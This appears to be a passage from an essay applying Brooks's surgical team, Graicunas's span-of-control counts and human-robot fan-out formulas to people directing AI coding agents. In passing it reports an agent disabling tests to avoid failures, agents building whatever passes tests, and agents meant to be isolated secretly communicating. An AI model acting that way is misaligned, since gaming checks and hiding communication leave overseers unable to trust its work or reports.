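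Later figures suggest that these other methods account for much of the gain. In *Organizing for Structured Programming*, Baker compared IBM's work on two NASA programmes, Apollo and Skylab. On software that simulated missions for ground support, output rose from 1,161 bytes of new code per man-month on Apollo to 3,756 on Skylab. The Skylab work used a library, structured programming and top-down development, but apparently not chief programmer teams. Experience gained on Apollo may also have contributed to the increase.

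IBM used a library and none of the other listed methods for the mission control software on both programmes, yet output fell from 1,547 bytes per man-month on one to 841 on the other. Productivity could change by a factor of almost two while the listed methods stayed the same, so a doubling on one project, such as the *Times* system, is weak evidence for any method.

By then IBM's Federal Systems Division had used chief programmer teams on projects of up to about 100,000 lines. Baker found it hard for a team to grow much beyond eight people, because the chief and the backup had to supervise all the others. He expected such a team to write no more than about 20,000 lines in its first year and 30,000 to 40,000 in each later year. Larger projects needed several teams. Baker tried having one team design a system and then create other teams, but this ran into trouble when the hardware, which was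 still under development, kept changing.

### Egoless teams and Mantei's comparison

Gerald Weinberg, a writer on the psychology of programming, had proposed nearly the opposite arrangement. In his "egoless" team, ten or fewer programmers read each other's code for errors and set goals by consensus. Leadership passes to whoever has the skills the team needs at the moment.

*The Effect of Programming Team Structures on Programming Tasks* (Mantei, 1981) compared teams with and without a central leader. In experiments on small groups, those without a central leader took longer and exchanged twice as many messages, but they found more and better solutions to difficult problems and were more satisfied. Groups with a central leader were faster on simple problems, but their leaders could become overloaded and tended to hear more good news than bad from below.

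Mantei concluded that a chief programmer team suits a simple, well-structured task with a strict deadline, and an egoless team suits a long, difficult one that requires contact with the customer. For large, straightforward and short projects, Mantei recommended a mixture in which a project leader directs senior programmers, who each lead a small egoless group. These recommendations conflict with Brooks's hope that surgical teams would build the most complex systems. But they come mostly from experiments on group problem solving, and Mantei did not measure programming teams.

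Neither arrangement became a general rule. IBM's *Improved Programming Technologies* (1974) listed chief programmer teams among six techniques that were "still evolving". Mantei cited the software consultant Edward Yourdon, who thought that effective chief programmers were rare and that most teams called chief programmer teams were poorly led. By 1980 the Federal Systems Division was delivering most of its software on time and within budget. In *The management of software engineering*, Mills (1980) attributed this to mathematical discipline in design. He also recommended inspection by colleagues and endorsed Weinberg's advice to criticise the design instead of its author. His approach combines the firm control of his original proposal with the mutual criticism of an egoless team.

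The *Times* system, the Information Bank, became a business. In Riptide's *An oral history of the epic collision between journalism and digital technology*, Bob November, a vice president at the newspaper in the 1970s, recalls that his job was to make services such as the Information Bank profitable. Columbia Journalism Review's *Actually, it's about Ethics, AI, and Journalism* (2019) follows the partnership between IBM and the *Times* to 1983, when the system, one of the most ambitious information systems of its time, shut down. The closure is not evidence that the programming was poor, because a well-built product can still fail to make money.

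### Which roles agents and tools can fill

The supporting roles Brooks described are easier to fill today than they were in 1975. Programmers' existing tools cover some of them, and agents can take on most of the others.

| Role | With agents | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | The director, or an agent that writes the core | Perhaps nobody understands the whole program |
| Copilot | An agent that reads and criticises the design | It may share the writer's errors, and it forgets earlier sessions |
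| Administrator | Software that starts sessions and limits spending | The director still sets priorities |
| Editor | An agent that writes documentation | It may not know the reasons for a decision |
| Secretaries | Ordinary software | Little is left for them to do |
| Program clerk | Git and stored test results | They record changes better than reasons |
| Toolsmith | The director or an agent | A faulty tool can mislead every agent |
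| Tester | Automatic tests, and agents that write them | Agents may build whatever passes |
| Language lawyer | The model's own knowledge | Its knowledge of new or rare languages may be poor |

In Carlini's compiler project, Git did the clerk's filing, one agent wrote documentation, and Carlini acted as toolsmith and tester. Some of these roles match Brooks's only loosely. Brooks's editor improves a draft written by the surgeon, who knows why the program was written the way it was, but a documentation agent often has to infer those reasons from the code and may guess wrong.

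Agents also remove two difficulties that IBM had with people. Junior programmers who worked as librarians sometimes grew bored and did sloppy work, so Baker recommended trained secretaries instead. Programmers who joined a team after its first members had finished all the interesting design could also become dissatisfied, so Baker advised leaving some creative design work for them. A director of agents can settle as much of the design as seems useful without worrying about morale.

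The copilot is harder to replace. Baker insisted that the backup be the chief's equal and act as a check on the chief. The chief could refuse a candidate he or she did not trust. A second agent running the same model is equal in ability, but it is less of a check if it makes the same mistakes. Brooks's copilot also remembered the whole program from one day to the next, while an agent has to read the code again in every session. At an assumed ten tokens per line, Carlini's 100,000 lines are about a million tokens, so an agent would normally read only the parts that seem relevant.

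### A surgeon who does not operate

The analogy is weakest for the team's leader, because a person directing agents may write no code and read little of it. Brooks's surgeon writes the program himself. Under IBM's guidelines, which Baker reports, the chief and the backup write the top-level code and the critical parts below it, and they review everything the others write. Other programmers join only to write well-defined functions within that framework.

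The volume of code makes such close involvement difficult. The chief programmer on the *Times* system spent 24 man-months on a program of 83,324 lines, about 170 lines per working day. Carlini's agents produced 100,000 lines in two weeks, about 10,000 per working day. To know that code as well as Brooks's surgeon knows his, a person would have to take in nearly sixty times as many lines each day as the *Times* chief programmer did.

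A director who wants a true surgical team can write the core personally and leave tests, tools, documentation and minor functions to agents. This keeps the design in one mind, but the program grows only as fast as that person can write and review. An agent could also be the surgeon, but it would have to write the core itself and have real authority over the other agents. In Destefanis and Aste's experiments, the title of coordinator alone did not give an agent that authority.

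Many directors are closer to Brooks's architect than to his surgeon. They specify what the program should do, and agents decide how to do it. Carlini worked this way when he set parts of the design and used tests to define success. Brooks would have approved of this division of labour only if the architect could suggest a way to implement every feature and would accept any other way that met the same goals. A director who cannot judge whether a feature is practical does not meet the first condition.

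Brooks also expected future specifications to have two versions, one in ordinary prose and one in formal notation. He warned that one must be the standard, because sailors with two clocks that disagree cannot tell which is right. Agents given both a written specification and a set of tests face the same problem. If the two conflict, an agent that has to pass the tests will probably follow the tests, so a director should check that they match the specification.

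Brooks's architect controls only what the user sees, and on a large project relies on surgeons to keep the inside of each part coherent. When agents write everything and the director looks only at the finished program, nobody has that job. The program can behave well and still be incoherent inside, which makes it harder for later agents to understand and change.

### Surgical teams of agents

Wu and colleagues built a team of agents on Brooks's model and compared it with other systems. Their earlier experiment on team size tested ten sizes, all with the same four kinds of role: product manager, architect, engineer and project manager. Token use per agent was lowest at eight agents for five of the eight applications and at six for a system that sells cinema tickets. For the other two, the paper gives 7.9 and 8.2, which are points on a smoothed curve, not actual team sizes.

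Tokens per agent do not measure productivity. Suppose one agent builds an application with 100,000 tokens. If a second agent joins and uses 60,000, and a third has nothing to do but still uses 20,000, the average falls from 100,000 to 60,000, while the director pays for 180,000 tokens and gets the same application.

Wu and colleagues then introduced their Surgical Team Model. A coordinator divides a task, assigns the parts to specialists in areas such as design, coding and testing, decides the order of work and combines the results. The specialists communicate mainly with the coordinator, in a star pattern, which limits the number of possible links. However, the comparisons with other systems did not vary team size, so they did not test whether larger teams benefit.

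The model also differs from the surgical team it is named after. Brooks's surgeon writes the program with help from the others, whereas here the specialists do the work and the coordinator manages them, which is closer to an ordinary department.

The researchers used five small web applications, such as an online shop and a birthday reminder, to compare their model with MetaGPT, an earlier system of agents with fixed roles, and with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They ran the tests on moonshot-v1-8k, an old language model with a context of about 8,000 tokens, so the results are weak evidence of how Claude Code performs with the models its users normally choose. The table gives the averages from the two comparisons.

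| | Surgical team | MetaGPT | Surgical team | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required functions completed | 84% | 51% | 85.7% | 82.0% |
| Working lines of code | 386 | 143 | 697 | 765 |
| Calls to the model | 10 | 15 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Tokens | 7,637 | 1,896 | 7,437 | 7,280 |
| Time (seconds) | 136.0 | 23.5 | 214.5 | 159.7 |

The surgical team clearly completed more than MetaGPT, but it used four times as many tokens and took almost six times as long. Wu and colleagues define efficiency as quality divided by cost but do not calculate it. By that definition MetaGPT is more efficient, with 27 percentage points of completion per thousand tokens against the surgical team's 11. A director might still prefer the surgical team, because a half-finished shop has much less than half the value of a finished one. The comparison does not show whether the surgical team completed more because of its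 structure or because of its larger budget.

The surgical team's 3.7-point advantage over Claude Code is too small to be convincing. Two of the five applications account for nearly all of it. The surgical team's results on the same applications varied by much more than that between the two comparisons. It completed 78% of the equipment-lending system in one and 100% in the other, and 88% and then 74.3% of one of the inventory systems. Such variation, or differences in how the researchers set up the runs, could easily explain the advantage.

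One pair of figures in the comparison with Claude Code is almost certainly wrong. Both teams reportedly used exactly 1,174 tokens on the other inventory system, although the surgical team wrote 861 working lines and Claude Code wrote 1,070. That is little more than one token per line, even before counting the instructions, compared with about 14 on the birthday reminder. The averages in the table include these two figures. Without this application, the averages rise to about 9,000 and 8,800 tokens, which are still about the same.

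The same application also accounts for most of the difference in speed. The surgical team took 462.8 seconds on it and Claude Code took 225.3. On the other four, the surgical team averaged 152 seconds and Claude Code 143, which makes the surgical team about 6% slower, compared with 34% across all five.

The researchers did not measure conceptual integrity, which was Brooks's reason for wanting surgical teams. They counted working functions and lines of code, but Brooks thought OS/360 had plenty of functions and too little unity. The applications were also too small to need much organisation. Brooks wrote that a team of ten can succeed with any structure if the whole job is within its reach. A better test would have teams extend the same large program many times, and then measure how hard it had become to understand and change.

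### Keeping the design whole

Design drift is the gradual loss of conceptual integrity as successive agents add to a program. It happened over generations in the cathedrals Brooks described, and it could happen within weeks in a project with thousands of short agent sessions. Carlini's compiler showed some signs of it, such as duplicate code and new features that broke old ones.

McKinney argues that agents make conceptual integrity more important. Adding a feature with an agent takes so little labour that there is almost no longer a practical reason to leave it out, but each addition still makes the program harder to understand. McKinney thinks the most successful developers will be those who keep the whole design in mind and choose well what to leave out, and that running the most sessions will matter less.

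Kent Beck, the programmer who developed extreme programming, reached a similar view through working with an agent. In his 2025 essay "Augmented Coding: Beyond the Vibes", he describes writing a library for storing ordered data. His first two attempts became so complicated that the agent could make no further progress. On the third, he took a larger part in the design and watched the agent work. He intervened when the agent kept repeating the same steps, added functions he had not requested, or disabled tests to avoid failures. Beck typed little of the code but cared about its quality as much as if he had typed it all.

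Beck's practice lets the director know the program as well as the surgeon would, without typing the code. But watching one agent this closely takes much of the director's attention, so one person cannot do it for sixteen. A less demanding compromise is to closely watch only the parts that other parts depend on, which are roughly the parts that Baker's chief and backup wrote themselves. Agents can then work more freely on functions that nothing else relies on, because a poor design there is easier to replace.

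Both accounts come from experienced programmers describing their own work, and neither compares a closely directed project with a loosely directed one. Better models may ease some of the problems, since a stronger agent might find and remove duplication without instructions. But it would still need information about which of several reasonable designs the director wants, and in a new session that information can come only from the code, the notes or the director.

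Brooks noticed that architects are cautious with their first system and then load the second with every idea they had held back. To prevent this, he advised deciding how much memory and running time each function is worth before building it. Memory is cheaper now, so a director of agents might instead ask how much code a function would add for every later session to read.

Riehle (2018), in *Chief Programmer Teams Alive And Well in Academia*, reports that the chief programmer team still works well in his research group, where a PhD student acts as chief programmer for software that forms part of the student's dissertation. The student is the natural choice because the chief should be the person who best understands what the system is for. A researcher who directs agents is in a similar position, and could keep control of the question and the argument while agents run analyses, check references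 and prepare figures. This extrapolates from one group's experience with human programmers.

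## Graicunas's count of a manager's relationships

Baker found that a chief programmer team could hardly grow beyond eight people, because the chief and the backup had to supervise all the others. Graicunas had tried to explain such limits in 1933. He argued that managers underestimate their burden because they count only the people who report to them, when they also have to deal with the relationships among those people and the groups they form.

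### Tom, Dick and Harry

The smallest example in Graicunas's paper, which Gulick and colleagues reprinted, is a manager called Tom with two subordinates, Dick and Harry. Tom has six relationships to consider:

- Two direct single relationships, one with Dick and one with Harry.
- Two cross relationships, which are what Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick. Tom has to keep both in mind when he arranges work for them to do together in his absence.
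- Two direct group relationships. Dick behaves differently when Harry is present, and Harry when Dick is, so dealing with either of them in company is not the same as dealing with him alone.

For n subordinates, the same reasoning gives n direct single relationships. Each subordinate has a view of n − 1 colleagues, so there are n(n − 1) cross relationships. This is twice Brooks's number of pairs, because Graicunas counted each direction separately.

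Dick can meet Tom with any combination of Dick's n − 1 colleagues. Each colleague is either present or absent, which gives 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations. The one with no colleagues present is already counted as a direct single relationship, so Dick has 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 direct group relationships. The same is true of every other subordinate, so there are n(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) in total.

The total is:

n + n(n − 1) + n(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) = n(2ⁿ⁻¹ + n − 1)

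| Subordinates | Direct single | Cross | Direct group | Total | Total by the lower count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 44 | 21 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 100 | 41 |
| 6 | 6 | 30 | 186 | 222 | 78 |
| 8 | 8 | 56 | 1,016 | 1,080 | 283 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 5,110 | 5,210 | 1,068 |

Graicunas also gave a lower count, in which each pair of subordinates counts once and each group counts once, whatever its size. The total is then 2ⁿ + n(n − 1)/2 − 1, and Tom has four relationships instead of six. Nickols (2011), in *The Span of Control and the Formulas of V.A. Graicunas*, mistakenly labels this the case where subordinates work independently. Both totals cover the same pairs and groups. Subordinates who worked independently would have no cross relationships, whereas the lower count only halves them.

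Nearly all the growth comes from the groups, which make the total more than double with each additional subordinate. Without them, the higher total would be n², which is 25 for five subordinates and 100 for ten. Adding a fifth subordinate creates 20 relationships for that person and nine more for each of the other four, so a 25% increase in staff raises the total by 127%, from 44 to 100.

### How Graicunas arrived at four or five

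The formula sets a limit only when combined with the number of relationships a manager can handle, and that number is the weakest part of the argument.

Graicunas began with the observation that most people can repeat no more than six digits after hearing them, and he thought other mental work had a similar limit. He also quoted the British general Sir Ian Hamilton, who believed that one person could effectively manage three to six others. Hamilton described a politician who took over the Munitions department, gave seventeen subordinates direct access to himself and nearly died of overwork while delaying everyone else.

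But if six items were the limit, Tom would reach it with only two subordinates, Dick and Harry. Graicunas assumed that a supervisor can watch at most 12 cross relationships and 28 direct group relationships. These are exactly the numbers for four subordinates, so the assumption already contains the conclusion. Five subordinates create 20 cross relationships and 75 direct group relationships, far above both limits, yet he allowed a maximum of five.

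Graicunas's arithmetic shows that the number of possible relationships grows much faster than the number of staff. It does not show that managers should stop at four, because he did not measure how many relationships any manager could handle. His claim that every possible grouping is easy to remember with four people and impossible with five is an impression. He also wrote that the 2,059 relationships of each member in a group of twelve explain many notorious military disasters, but he named none.

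### Subordinates whose work does not meet

Graicunas's exception for routine work was part of a broader exception for subordinates whose work has little contact with their colleagues' work. He thought this was common at the lowest level of an organisation, where each worker has a separate task. It could also happen higher up. The general commanding a British infantry division in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them led similar infantry brigades and had no regular cross relationships. A head office can likewise direct many branches that are far apart and have little to do with each other.

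This fits Hamilton's rule of thumb that groups should number about three near the top of an organisation and about six near the bottom. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* finds a similar pattern by modelling an organisation that minimises wages and decision delays together. In that model, spans should widen towards the bottom, but the difference between levels shrinks as wages matter less compared with time.

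Lyndall Urwick, a British management consultant who had helped Graicunas with the paper, wrote the exception into the rule by saying that a superior can directly supervise at most five or six subordinates "whose work interlocks". In *V.A. Graicunas and the Span of Control* (1974), Urwick argued that in business the rule does not apply at the lowest level of supervision, because workers there repeat the same operation, managers control the work through each person's output figures, and senior workers often act as unofficial leaders.

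Graicunas expected the exceptions to become less important because businesses were becoming more specialised, and specialists depend on each other more than branches that all do the same thing.

### Possible relationships and actual work

A possible relationship may never need a manager's attention. Nelson (1966), in *Management Theory and the Economic Size of Organizations*, drew on a textbook by Harold Koontz and Cyril O'Donnell to argue that a manager's load depends on how often each relationship needs attention and how much it needs. In a life insurance company, for example, the actuary may deal with the controller every day and rarely with the director of agencies, although all three report to the same executive. Rogers (1972), in *Span of Control*, also criticised Graicunas for leaving out frequency and severity.

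Whether one manager can handle ten subordinates depends on how long each cross relationship takes, not just on the number of relationships. Suppose a manager spends 30 minutes a day on each subordinate and one minute on each cross relationship, and ignores groups. Five subordinates then take 170 minutes a day and ten take 390. If each cross relationship takes ten minutes instead, five subordinates take almost six hours and ten take twenty hours, which makes a team of ten impossible.

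Nelson also thought the formula could understate the problem, because three or more subordinates may deal with each other as a group, not just in pairs. But he saw several ways to make the relationships less demanding, such as training, clear plans and the authority to act without asking. Receiving a progress report is easy compared with making a decision after a meeting. Nelson's example of a very wide span was the Roman Catholic Church, which manages it because its policies change slowly, its priests train for years and it has elaborate written guidelines.

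The best-known attack on the rule, *The Proverbs of Administration* (Simon, 1946), compared the principles of management to proverbs because each has an equally plausible opposite. Managers should have few subordinates, but matters should also pass through as few levels as possible, and these aims conflict in a large organisation. Simon described two plausible plans for the same small health department, and the rule about spans gives no basis for choosing between them. One appoints a chief inspector and a head nurse to relieve an overloaded health officer, and the other abolishes both posts to reduce delays.

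Simon also complained that writers had proposed three, five and even eleven as the right number of subordinates without explaining why. This was unfair to Graicunas, whose explanation had appeared in a book that Simon cited. But that explanation depends on an assumed limit, so Simon's objection still has merit.

Simon's main opponent was Luther Gulick, one of the editors of that book. In *A Blast at the Past* (2013), Georgiou replied that Gulick had never claimed to know a single best number. Gulick had complained that nobody had studied the question properly. He expected the span to depend on the manager's ability and energy, and to be wider where the work was routine, the organisation was stable and everyone worked in the same place. If so, researchers should ask what makes a span wider or narrower rather than search for one best number.

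### How many people managers really lead

Many managers have exceeded Graicunas's limit. Rogers reports a 1951 survey by the American Management Association, in which only 17 of 100 large companies had five or fewer executives reporting to the president, and more than half had nine or more. The survey does not show that these wide spans made the companies do better.

Spans also vary greatly with the work. *Span of Control and Public Organizations* (Meier and Bohte, 2003) summarises Joan Woodward's study of more than 200 British industrial firms. Chief executives had a median of six subordinates, close to Urwick's figure, while first-line supervisors in mass production averaged 50 and had as many as 90. Gerald Bell interviewed supervisors and employees in a community hospital and found narrower spans where either the subordinates' jobs or the supervisor's job was more complex. He found that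 how closely supervisors watched their staff made no difference to the span.

Meier and Bohte tested Gulick's ideas on 678 Texas school districts, which averaged 13.8 teachers per administrator and ranged from 3 to about 30. As Gulick would have expected, administrators had fewer teachers each in districts with higher teacher turnover, and more where teachers were experienced. After allowing for funding, class size and students' backgrounds, ten more teachers per administrator was associated with an average test score about one point higher. This effect is small, and good performance may be the cause of the wider span, since a district that works well may need fewer administrators.

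Gallup, a polling company, has more recent figures for the United States. In *Span of Control*, Harter reports that the median has held steady at five to six people per manager, while the average rose from 10.9 in 2024 to 12.1 in 2025. The average is much higher than the median because a few managers have very large teams. About two thirds of managers lead fewer than ten people, and 13% lead 25 or more.

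Even the largest of these teams can be small by some technology companies' standards. Meta planned an applied AI engineering team with 50 employees for each manager, twice what companies usually regard as the outer limit (Zillman, 2026, *Meta's new AI team has 50 engineers per boss*), though the plan is not evidence that the arrangement works.

Gallup found that the quality of the manager matters more than the size of the team. Highly talented managers stayed more engaged in their work even with 25 or more subordinates and a heavy workload of their own, while the engagement of less talented managers fell as their teams and workloads grew. Regardless of team size, employees who strongly agreed that they had received meaningful feedback in the past week were also much more likely to be engaged than others (about seven in ten compared with one in four).

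These results concern engagement, not output, and an employee who already likes the job may find the same conversation more meaningful. Gallup also sells tools for selecting managers, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Its advice still implies a limit on team size. Weekly conversations of 15 to 30 minutes with each employee, as it recommends, would take 6 to 13 hours for a team of 25 and 13 to 25 hours for a team of 50. That total grows only in proportion to team size because it leaves out cross and group relationships.

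Rogers describes a case at the retailer Sears that also suggests the span depends on the manager. Some store managers delegated widely, as the company wanted, while others appointed intermediate supervisors and kept few direct subordinates. Sears made the two groups swap stores, hoping that the second group would keep the wide spans at their new stores, but those managers soon appointed intermediate supervisors again.

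### Urwick's defence

Urwick defended the rule in a 1956 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, which Nickols summarises. By then companies had reasons to prefer wide spans, which require fewer managers, shorten the chain of command and make subordinates take more responsibility. Some successful companies also had spans well above five or six.

Urwick accepted that wide spans have advantages but thought the resulting confusion and indecision often outweigh them. An overstretched manager communicates poorly and decides slowly, so subordinates start to feel that "those in authority do not know their own minds". These problems are harder to see than a manager's salary, which may be why companies overlook them.

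Evidence from airlines also supports the defence. *Supervisory Span, Relational Coordination and Flight Departure Performance* compared supervisors with different spans and found that smaller spans improved performance. Supervisors with fewer subordinates achieved better coordination among them.

This result seems to contradict the one from Texas schools, but Urwick's condition about interlocking work may explain the difference. Teachers mostly work in separate classrooms, whereas a flight cannot leave until several people have finished tasks that depend on each other.

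That condition also makes the rule hard to test. A defender can explain any successful team of twenty by saying that its members' work did not interlock, and any failure by saying that it did. A fair test needs to measure how much the work interlocks independently of the outcome. This is difficult for people, because many of their conversations go unrecorded. It is easier for agents, because software can record every message and shared file, as in the experiments by Destefanis and Aste.

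### Ten agents, term by term

There is little direct evidence about the best span for agents. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) compared hierarchies of agents designed by people with hierarchies designed by language models. The human designs performed best and had the most even spans, with a variance of 1.48. The language models' designs had a variance of 5.08 when a second model criticised them and 7.48 when it did not. This suggests that sharing supervision evenly helps, but the hierarchies also differed in other ways, such as how evenly they placed workers across levels, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of span.

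*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) likewise leaves open how many agents a human expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. According to the paper, the answer probably depends on the goal, the field and whether low cost or reliability matters more.

Graicunas's formula can help here in a more limited way, by separating the relationships that agents create from those they avoid. The table applies it to one director and ten agents, using Graicunas's higher count. The figures are new calculations, not measurements or published results.

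| Arrangement | Direct single | Cross | Direct group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated agents with unrelated tasks | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Five separate pairs, with each pair's work judged together | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Agents that can all message each other | 10 | 90 | 0 | 100 |
| The same, with the work of all ten judged as a whole | 10 | 90 | 10 | 110 |
| Two separate teams of five, with every combination in each team judged | 10 | 40 | 150 | 200 |
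| One team of ten, with every combination judged | 10 | 90 | 5,110 | 5,210 |

The ten direct single relationships remain in every arrangement, because the director deals with every agent individually. If the agents are isolated from one another, these are the only relationships, fewer than the 18 that Graicunas would count for a manager with three people. The work still grows with the team, however, and *OrchVis* (2025) cites earlier research that the effort of directly coordinating agents increases at least in proportion to their number. The number of agents the director can manage in a day then depends on how much time each one takes.

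Each of these relationships may also demand more of a manager with an agent than with an experienced employee. In Texas, administrators each had fewer teachers where turnover was high, probably because newcomers need more supervision. Agents with no memory of earlier sessions start every session as newcomers.

To be isolated, agents need separate work as well as no communication with each other. Carlini's sixteen agents exchanged no messages, but they still had cross relationships because they overwrote each other's fixes on the Linux kernel. The four agents in mempko's example worked on separate codebases, so they came closer to isolation.

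If the agents can all message each other, 90 cross relationships are possible and the total rises to 100. Graicunas's total for five people, the most he would allow a manager, also happens to be 100. But the two totals include different kinds of relationships, so they don't show that ten agents are as hard to manage as five people. Graicunas himself wrote that nobody could assign comparable weights to the different kinds.

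Cross relationships also mean something different with agents. While Tom has to consider whether Dick and Harry get on, a director has to consider whether one agent relies on another's results, contradicts them or fails to pass on what the other needs. Graicunas counted these relationships in both directions, which suits agents well because one agent may depend on another agent's file without the second reading anything the first produces. Many of the 90 cross relationships among ten agents may not exist in practice. If the agents work in a chain and each passes its results to the next, there are only nine.

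The director does not have to keep all of these relationships in mind, because software can prevent some conflicts, such as two agents claiming the same task. Agents' messages also leave a record that the director can look up, unlike Dick's opinion of Harry. But the record helps only if the director knows the channel exists. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had been communicating, so a director may not know which cross relationships exist.

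The group relationships change most with agents. Graicunas included them because people behave differently when others are present. An agent working in its own context doesn't know about the others unless someone tells it, so a director can instruct it the same way whether it has one colleague or twenty. If this were the only consideration, the 5,110 group relationships would disappear.

They arise again when the director has to judge several agents' work together. Two changes to a program may each be correct but fail when combined, as with the rounding rule in Destefanis and Aste's invoice programs.

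However, the director rarely has to judge every possible combination of changes. Ten changes can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, but if users will only ever receive all ten together, only that combination has to work. To find the source of a fault, the director can add the changes one at a time and run the tests after each addition, which takes nine tests of combined work. Judging the work as a whole therefore adds only 10 relationships in the table, or one by Graicunas's lower count.

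The large figure is realistic if each of the ten agents writes a feature that users can switch on or off, because users can then create any of the 1,013 combinations. Automated tests can cover many of them, but a person still has to decide what should happen when two features conflict.

Research may produce a similar problem, though this is an extrapolation from software. Ten agents that each summarise a different paper work almost independently. If the director then wants to combine the ten summaries into a single argument, any two may contradict each other, and three that agree in pairs may still be inconsistent as a set. No test will detect these inconsistencies, so the director has to find them by reading the summaries together.

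How the work is arranged therefore affects the total far more than the number of agents does. Dividing a team of ten into two separate teams of five cuts the total from 5,210 to 200, and dividing it into five separate pairs cuts it to 30. The total falls this much only if the work can be divided the same way. If a change by one pair can break another pair's work, the relationship between them still exists, and the director is likely to discover it only when the parts are combined.

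## How many agents one person has time to direct

Even when agents never affect each other's work, each one takes up some of the director's time, and one person can attend to only one agent at a time. In the early 2000s, researchers studying people who control several robots worked out a formula for how many robots one person can handle.

### Neglect time and interaction time

In the 2003 paper *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich called the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once the fan-out. It depends on two times:

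- Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level.
- Interaction time is how long the operator needs to understand the robot's situation, decide what it should do and tell it.

One example is a robot that drives in a given direction until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Its neglect time is how long it drives before stopping. Its interaction time is how long the operator takes to see where it is and choose a new direction.

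Each robot takes up a share of the operator's time equal to the interaction time divided by the two times together. Fan-out is the number of such shares that fit into the whole:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The 1 is the robot the operator is dealing with while the others work. A car has almost no neglect time, so a driver's fan-out is 1. A factory robot that runs for months after a day of setup gives its operator a very high fan-out.

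The formula works for agents if a run is the time an agent works before it next needs its director. Suppose an agent runs for 30 minutes and then needs 6 minutes of attention. The director can keep 30/6 + 1 = 6 such agents busy. A better agent might run for four hours and then need 40 minutes of attention, because it has done more work for the director to read and decide on. The director can keep 240/40 + 1 = 7 of these busy.

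The runs are eight times as long, but the director can handle only one more agent because the attention per run has grown almost sevenfold. The span would still be 6 if attention had grown eightfold, to 48 minutes, and would be 41 if it had stayed at 6 minutes. Longer runs widen the span only if attention grows more slowly than run length.

Olsen and Goodrich pointed out that a designer can lengthen a robot's neglect time without helping its operator. A robot that takes its orders in formal logic might work alone for much longer, but writing the orders could take more time than it saves. Likewise, an AI agent may run all afternoon on a very detailed specification, but its director may not save time overall, because the hours spent writing the specification are also interaction time.

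### Operators with two to eight robots

In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) tested the formula on 12 people, who each controlled teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. The robots had eight minutes to fetch objects from a maze. Whenever a robot reached an object, the operator had to find a city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for examining a camera image. At the end, the maze blew up, destroying any robots still inside. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

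Operators collected more objects as team size increased to six robots, but eight robots brought no further increase. The larger teams collected only about three more objects than teams of two, although they reached some deeper in the maze. Operators also lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four. The best team size was between four and six, depending on how much a robot is worth compared with an object.

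The formula did not predict this reliably. Its answer rose with the size of the team used to measure the two times. Operators with only two robots often changed a robot's route before it needed help, which shortened the measured neglect time. Operators with eight robots left each one alone for longer. Only the measurements from teams of six and eight gave predictions in the right range. A director with a single agent may interrupt it just as often, and the formula would then underestimate how many agents that director could handle.

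Interactions were on average about two seconds shorter with eight robots than with two. But as the teams grew, operators became worse at choosing which robot to help next, judged against the researchers' estimate of the best choice. An overloaded operator may therefore seem as efficient as ever while the robot that most needs help waits.

### Waiting and switching

The simple formula assumes that an operator helps a robot as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, measured how far operators fall short of this. Twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on missions against air defences. The drones followed a plan, which the operators had to change when something unexpected happened.

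The drones waited while the operator worked out what to do (81.5 seconds on average), was busy with another drone (35.0 seconds), or had not noticed a problem (263.7 seconds). Unnoticed problems caused 63% of the waiting in sessions with 7 changes of plan and 72% in sessions with 13.

The time spent working out what to do already belongs to interaction time. Cummings and Mitchell added the rest to the formula as waiting time:

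fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

This lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the operators' display. The smallest drop, 36%, was with the most automated display, where drones armed and fired their weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another display warned of busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes, but its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones in trouble. Only three people used each display, so the differences between displays are weak evidence.

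When Crandall and Cummings applied this version to their own robots, its predictions varied less with team size but were too low. One reason may be that the formula treats waiting like interaction, even though a waiting robot does not take the operator's time.

An agent usually does nothing while it waits for its director, whereas a waiting drone may fly into enemy fire. A director can therefore start more agents than the formula allows and accept that some will be idle. But the extra agents won't increase the amount of work done. If each run needs 6 minutes of the director's attention, an hour is enough for only ten runs, however many agents are waiting.

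Switching between agents also takes time, because the director has to remember what each one was doing and why. Cummings and Mitchell could not separate this switching time from the rest of the interaction. Olsen and Goodrich suspected that switching time limits fan-out more than anything else, no matter how capable the robots are.

Operators also need some idle time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time, but the formula assumes the director is always busy. The table shows how the two examples change if each switch takes an assumed four minutes, and if the director is busy no more than 70% of the time.

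| | 30-minute runs | 4-hour runs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| With four minutes to switch | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| With the director busy 70% of the time | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| With both | 2.8 | 4.5 |

With both corrections, longer runs look much better than they did at first, because the director switches less often. This advantage shrinks if a longer run also gives the director more to remember. The 70% figure comes from people supervising vehicles, and reading code or research may be more or less tiring than that.

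### The novelty bottleneck

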